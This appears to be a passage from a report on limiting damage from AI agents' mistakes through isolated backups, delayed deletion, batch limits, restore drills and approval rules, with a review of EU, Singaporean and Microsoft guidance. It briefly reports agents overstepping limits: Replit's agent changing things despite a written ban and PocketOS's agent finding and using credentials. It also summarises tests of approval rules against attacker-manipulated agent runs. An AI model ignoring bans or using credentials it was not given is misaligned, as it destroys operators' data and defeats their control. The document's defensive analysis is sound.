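The shop can improve most of the numbers in its expected-loss calculation by making undos fail less often, preventing the agent's mistakes from affecting the backups, and limiting how much one mistake can destroy. Evidence that these measures work comes mostly from companies' accounts of their own systems.

### Backups the agent cannot delete

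The simplest protection is to keep backups under an account the agent can't use. If the live server sends its own backups to storage, it has to hold a credential for that storage. An agent working on the server may find the credential, much as PocketOS's agent found a token. A separate backup system can avoid this by logging in to the server and fetching the data itself.

Separate accounts lower the share of mistakes that also disable the undo. If 1% of the shop's drills fail, cutting this share of mistakes from 10% to 1% would reduce its expected loss from about $10.94 to about $2.04 per action. The data at UniSuper, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club survived in copies that the deletions could not reach. However, someone has to manage another account, and whoever is on duty at night may not have the password.

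IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends blocking an agent's access to a tool instead of instructing the agent not to use it. Agents can ignore instructions, as Replit's agent did when it made changes despite a written ban.

Write-once storage goes further by preventing anyone, including administrators, from changing or deleting a file before a set date. This protects the copies from anyone using a borrowed administrator's password, but the company must pay for every copy until its date arrives and can't erase a customer's personal details early. Closing the account may still remove the files, so the copies should be in a separate account from the live system.

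Copies should also differ in kind. A database export can survive a mistaken deletion in the database, but Google warns that a file system fault can ruin both if they are stored on the same file system. In February 2011 Gmail lost data that its internal copies could not replace, and Google restored it from tape. Staff had rehearsed this many times and recovered over 99% of the data sooner than they had estimated. Google still describes the four-day outage as perhaps too long, and now suggests 24 hours as a starting limit for such services.

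### Delayed deletion

Soft deletion, which Atlassian committed to after its outage, hides deleted data for a waiting period, so undoing the deletion takes little work and is less likely to fail. According to Google, common waiting periods are 15 to 60 days, and people report most hijacked accounts and damaged data within 60 days.

A program can bypass a trash folder, so Google also recommends that the storage system itself delay deletion, which it calls lazy deletion. This is especially useful with agents, because they often write and run deletion code. Google found that its worst sudden deletions came from developers who worked on such code without knowing the existing software, and an agent new to a company's systems is in a similar position. The delay has to cover every way of deleting data, which Railway's did not, and the agent must not be able to shorten it.

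Keeping deleted data takes up storage and may conflict with promises to erase personal information quickly. It also doesn't help when an agent overwrites data. If the agent sets every price in the shop to zero, the old prices won't be in the trash folder. A history of earlier versions would help recover the prices, but Google found such histories of little use after most accidental deletions, because some of its systems removed an item's history along with the item.

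### Saving the earlier state

An agent's software can save a copy before each change and block the change if saving fails. Waghmare and Sufi require a company to specify what it will save, how it will restore it and how long it will keep it. The record of each action must identify the saved copy. Being able to restore a file doesn't justify letting the agent make a payment or change someone's access rights.

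They simulated this on recorded agent runs containing 59 additions to files. Only 15 of the additions, about a quarter, met the conditions. The saved copies restored all 15 files exactly, though this is a small sample.

*Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to software releases. Before switching to a new version, the system saves what it needs to go back, prepares a rollback routine and sets a deadline. If something fails before the release is complete, or the deadline passes, the system runs the routine. It logs the outcome only after the routine has run, as "rolled back" if the routine finished and "failed" if it didn't.

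Qin and colleagues caused 1,200 failures at 12 points in the process. The log matched the version actually running in all 600 trials of their method, but in 200 of 600 trials of a variant that left a partly completed release running. Accuracy matters here because an engineer or agent will use the log to decide what to do next. However, the method does not cover a machine that stops in the middle of a rollback, and the trials don't show whether the old version could read data written by the new one.

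### Limits on the size of a change

Suppose the shop's database lets agents change at most 1,000 orders before a program checks the order counts and totals against a saved copy. If losing 1,000 orders costs $2,000 and 10% of undos fail, the expected loss is about seven cents per action, compared with $10.05 when a failed undo costs $1,000,000. Limiting the damage can therefore reduce expected loss more than a large improvement in backups.

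The database has to enforce the limit, because a single command can change every row. The limit must also apply to all the agents combined, or ten agents could each change 1,000 orders. The limit slows the work, and a successful first batch can give false confidence, as it did at Atlassian.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in one of IMDA's case studies, caps the total its payroll agent can pay. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises a maximum based on salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks any payments beyond it. The cap limits losses from an inflated payroll but would not by itself prevent payments to the wrong people.

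Limits help less when large changes are normal. In February 2012, Google began using a redesigned program to remove music that users had deleted. A timing fault made it delete other tracks too. Google discovered this in March, after a user complained that songs were being skipped. By then, the program had wrongly removed about 600,000 references to audio files, affecting 21,000 users. Nobody had noticed sooner, partly because the program was supposed to delete a lot of music.

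Google suggests an alert when total deletions reach an extreme level, such as ten times their 95th percentile. To catch damage too slow to trigger such an alert, Gmail runs programs every day that look for inconsistent data, and its developers expect to find the bugs that cause it within 24 hours. These programs use a significant share of Gmail's computing power. Early detection matters because the last good copy may expire before anyone notices the damage. In a study of 19 recoveries at Google, the hardest involved damage that staff discovered weeks or months after releasing the faulty software.

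### Automated restore drills

Google recommends running restore tests automatically and continuously, because people neglect tests they have to organise by hand. It also recommends an alert whenever a test doesn't report success, so a lack of messages, like the one that misled GitLab, would be treated as a failure.

Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* judges a drill by whether the restored data is correct, returns within the recovery time objective, and is recent enough to meet the recovery point objective. The shop's restore from its nightly backup would miss both objectives, since it would finish after the 16:00 deadline and lack 1,200 orders. For agents' mistakes, Waghmare and Sufi would also check that the restore preserved later work.

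Google's music recovery shows how much a rehearsal can help. The tape team had tried a new tool a few weeks earlier in the company's annual disaster exercise, and they used it to find the lost files on more than 5,000 tapes. They expected the restore to take two days, but an outside company failed to deliver 1,862 of the tapes and 17 others were faulty. The work took five days, spread over a week because of an unrelated outage.

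About 161,000 of the lost tracks had never reached the tapes. Google replaced most of them from its music store and asked users' devices to upload the rest again, which took over a week more. Rehearsal had prepared staff for surprises but had not exposed the missing copies. Google says its regular tests have found empty backups, slow restores and many other faults, but it gives no counts, so the tests' effect on the undo failure rate is unknown.

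### Linking an agent's authority to drills

A company could use its drill results to decide how much an agent may do alone. Suppose the shop accepts an expected loss of up to $2.50 per action. Above that level, a $2 approval that catches 80% of mistakes saves more than it costs. As before, one action in 10,000 is a harmful mistake, and a successful undo costs $500. The table uses the highest plausible failure rate after a run of drills without a failure.

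| Clean drills in a row | Highest plausible undo failure rate | Largest loss the agent may risk in one action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $25,000 |
| 12 | 22% | About $110,000 |
| 30 | 10% | About $260,000 |
| 120 | 2.5% | About $990,000 |

Staff would turn these sums into limits on rows, files or dollars. A drill would count only if staff restored the same kind of data that the agent can change, without using any account available to the agent, so restoring program files would not widen the agent's authority over the orders database. The short list of forbidden actions would still apply. The shop should never use the full limit in the last row, because it has only $800,000 in reserve.

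If a drill failed, or a month passed without a successful one, the agent would return to the first row immediately, and staff would have to fix any fault and begin a new run of drills. A failed undo in real use would count as a failed drill. The permission system should itself check the date of the last successful drill, so that the agent's authority expires unless somebody renews it.

Changes to the system should also trigger new drills. IMDA lists new models, modified tools and declining performance as reasons to review an agent, and the shop could add database upgrades. Someone other than the agent's users should choose what to restore in each drill, because users who want the agent to keep its authority may pick easy tests.

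The scheme is untested, and the limits depend on the figures invented for the shop. If the agent made ten times as many mistakes, even 120 clean drills would justify risking only about $80,000 per action.

Dayos, a software company in another of IMDA's case studies, uses a simpler scheme for its internal IT requests. It scores each type of request by severity, reversibility and how realistic human review is. An agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

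According to IMDA's account, errors in the first group cause no lasting damage because every action is reversible. But the group includes requests for access, and someone wrongly given access to confidential files may read them before the next audit. Waghmare and Sufi would require approval for every change to access rights. Dayos plans to reconsider its limits as safeguards prove effective in use, but the case study doesn't mention testing whether staff can reverse the actions.

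### Three tasks under the scheme

Suppose an agent edits the shop's code repository, the store of its program files and their history. Losing a week of the developers' work would cost $50,000, so the agent would need 12 clean drills before it could work freely. If the shop has a dozen repositories, an automated job could restore a different one each day and complete the 12 drills in under two weeks. At least some drills should include removing an agent's change after a colleague has saved another change on top of it.

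The agent would work on its own branch, a separate line of versions, and would not have permission to rewrite the shared history. A backup system would copy the repository to another account. Merging the branch should need a separate permission if merging automatically releases the software to customers, because restoring the repository wouldn't reverse what the software had done after its release. The agent should also not be able to make a private repository public, because that could disclose a password by mistake.

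Changing the structure of the live orders database is riskier, because a failed undo could cost $1,000,000. The shop can divide the work so that most steps put much less at risk:

1. The agent tries the change on a recent copy of the database, and staff rehearse going back.
2. The backup system takes a snapshot under its own account and loads it on a spare machine to check it.
3. The agent adds new columns beside the old ones and fills them in batches of 1,000 orders. A program compares counts and totals after each batch.
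4. For a week, the shop's software writes each new order in both the old and the new form.
5. A person approves the deletion of the old columns.

Under the scheme, the agent could carry out the third step without any clean drills, because each batch risks only about $2,000. Writing orders in both forms lets the shop go back without losing recent ones. If staff had to restore the snapshot three hours after taking it, they would lose 300 orders. The final deletion needs approval no matter how many drills have succeeded, because the possible loss exceeds the shop's reserves. Success with earlier migrations is also weak evidence about the next one, since each changes different data.

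Drills can test whether staff are able to stop customer emails during a half-hour hold, but they can't make sent emails reversible. Once the hold ends, the shop should assume that every undo will fail, so the agent stays in the first row of the table. If a wrong email costs the shop $20 per recipient, the agent could email up to 1,250 customers before the possible loss reached $25,000. Emailing 50,000 customers would put $1,000,000 at risk and need approval, but one person could approve the text and the recipient list together.

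This is more permissive than Waghmare and Sufi's policy, under which an agent should never email customers on its own. IMDA also lists sending communications among the actions that may need approval. Their caution is reasonable when a message could contain another customer's details, because the harm would fall on someone who never accepted the risk. The shop could review any message the agent writes freely and let it send order confirmations from a fixed template.

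### What does it cost to ask people instead?

One argument for basing permissions on reversibility is that people would receive fewer approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by applying several rules to recorded runs of agents on simulated tasks. They counted how often each rule would have required approval in 1,209 harmless runs. They also checked whether each rule would have paused the action that served the attack in 29 runs where an attacker had manipulated the agent.

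| Rule for requiring approval | Requests in harmless runs | Attack actions paused, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the most severe actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Any action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 |
| Reversibility class, with extra caution after reading data | 1,904 | 29 |
| The same, but treating web pages as ordinary reading | 1,891 | 18 |

Using reversibility classes produced nine more approval requests than the simple rule about changes, so it didn't save reviewers any work. The two rules produced the same number of requests in 1,196 of the runs. Saving copies of files beforehand removed only one request. Reversibility can reduce approvals only if agents make many changes that people can fully undo, and these agents apparently made few.

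The rule with extra caution paused all 29 attack actions, but the 11 additional pauses depended on how Waghmare and Sufi treated web pages. All runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model. No person received a request, and a real refusal might have changed what the agent did next.

The 1,904 requests amount to about 1.6 per run, or one for every five actions. If the shop ran 1,000 such tasks a day and a reviewer spent eight seconds on each request, as Yan's participants did, the reviews would take three and a half hours a day. *When the Agent Asks Forgiveness Instead of Permission* (2026), a post on the practitioner's blog tianpan.co, warns that people who must approve every action start approving out of habit within a week. It suggests a limit of, for example, two requests per session, reserved for irreversible actions and those where the agent is unsure.

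A budget would save time, but Yan's results don't suggest that it would make people more careful. If the budget ran out just before the most dangerous action, the agent could still take that action unless the system stopped it.

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. Inserting an obviously dangerous request now and then, as Anthropic did in its experiment with testers, would distinguish between the two.

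Routine approval also becomes less common as tasks get more complex. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. It argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action.

For damage that staff can restore, the shop's numbers support relying on undo rather than routine approval. If undo fails 10% of the time, adding a reviewer who catches 13.6% of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did, would lower the expected loss per action from about $10.05 to $8.68. Cutting the undo failure rate to 2% instead would lower it to $2.05, about the same as adding a reviewer who catches 80% of mistakes.

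The comparison assumes that the company has measured its failure rate and that somebody notices each mistake in time. It also doesn't apply to disclosures, where approval may be the only protection left. Better drills and fewer, better-chosen approvals would therefore complement each other, but a company that has never tested its backups can't use this argument to justify dropping approvals.

### What do current rules and guidance require?

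The EU AI Act's article on human oversight covers reversal for high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* (text as of 27 July 2026). The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard, "override or reverse" its output and to stop it in a safe state, according to the details reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

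Reversing an AI system's output may not undo its consequences. An employer can reject a system's ranking of applicants but can't recall rejection emails that an agent has already sent. Similarly, stopping an agent safely doesn't restore what it deleted. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems, doesn't require anyone to prove that recovery works, and an agent that maintains a shop's database probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

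Article 14 also requires that the people in charge be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. This criticism applies to approval requests because the number a reviewer receives depends largely on how a company uses the agent.

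Singapore's framework covers reversibility more directly. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents the framework as guidance for organisations, not law. The May 2026 version of IMDA's text treats reversibility as one factor in how much harm an agent could do, and contrasts a meeting, which an agent can reschedule, with an email to an outsider. It also suggests that humans approve permanent deletions, payments and other irreversible actions.

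IMDA advises organisations to test whether an agent completes its tasks, follows policies, uses the right tools and handles errors. It doesn't advise them to test whether they can restore a backup or reverse an agent's action, so a company could follow the advice and still classify deletions as reversible because of a backup that nobody has tried to restore.

In September, Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The 37-page document aims to keep people in meaningful control and will guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the draft, models must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around a rule (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Microsoft is still seeking comments on the draft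 (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*).

Such rules could prevent some accidents. Under them, PocketOS's agent might have stopped when its credential didn't work instead of using another one. But no one can tell from a code for models whether a customer's backups will load, because that depends on the customer's systems and cloud provider.
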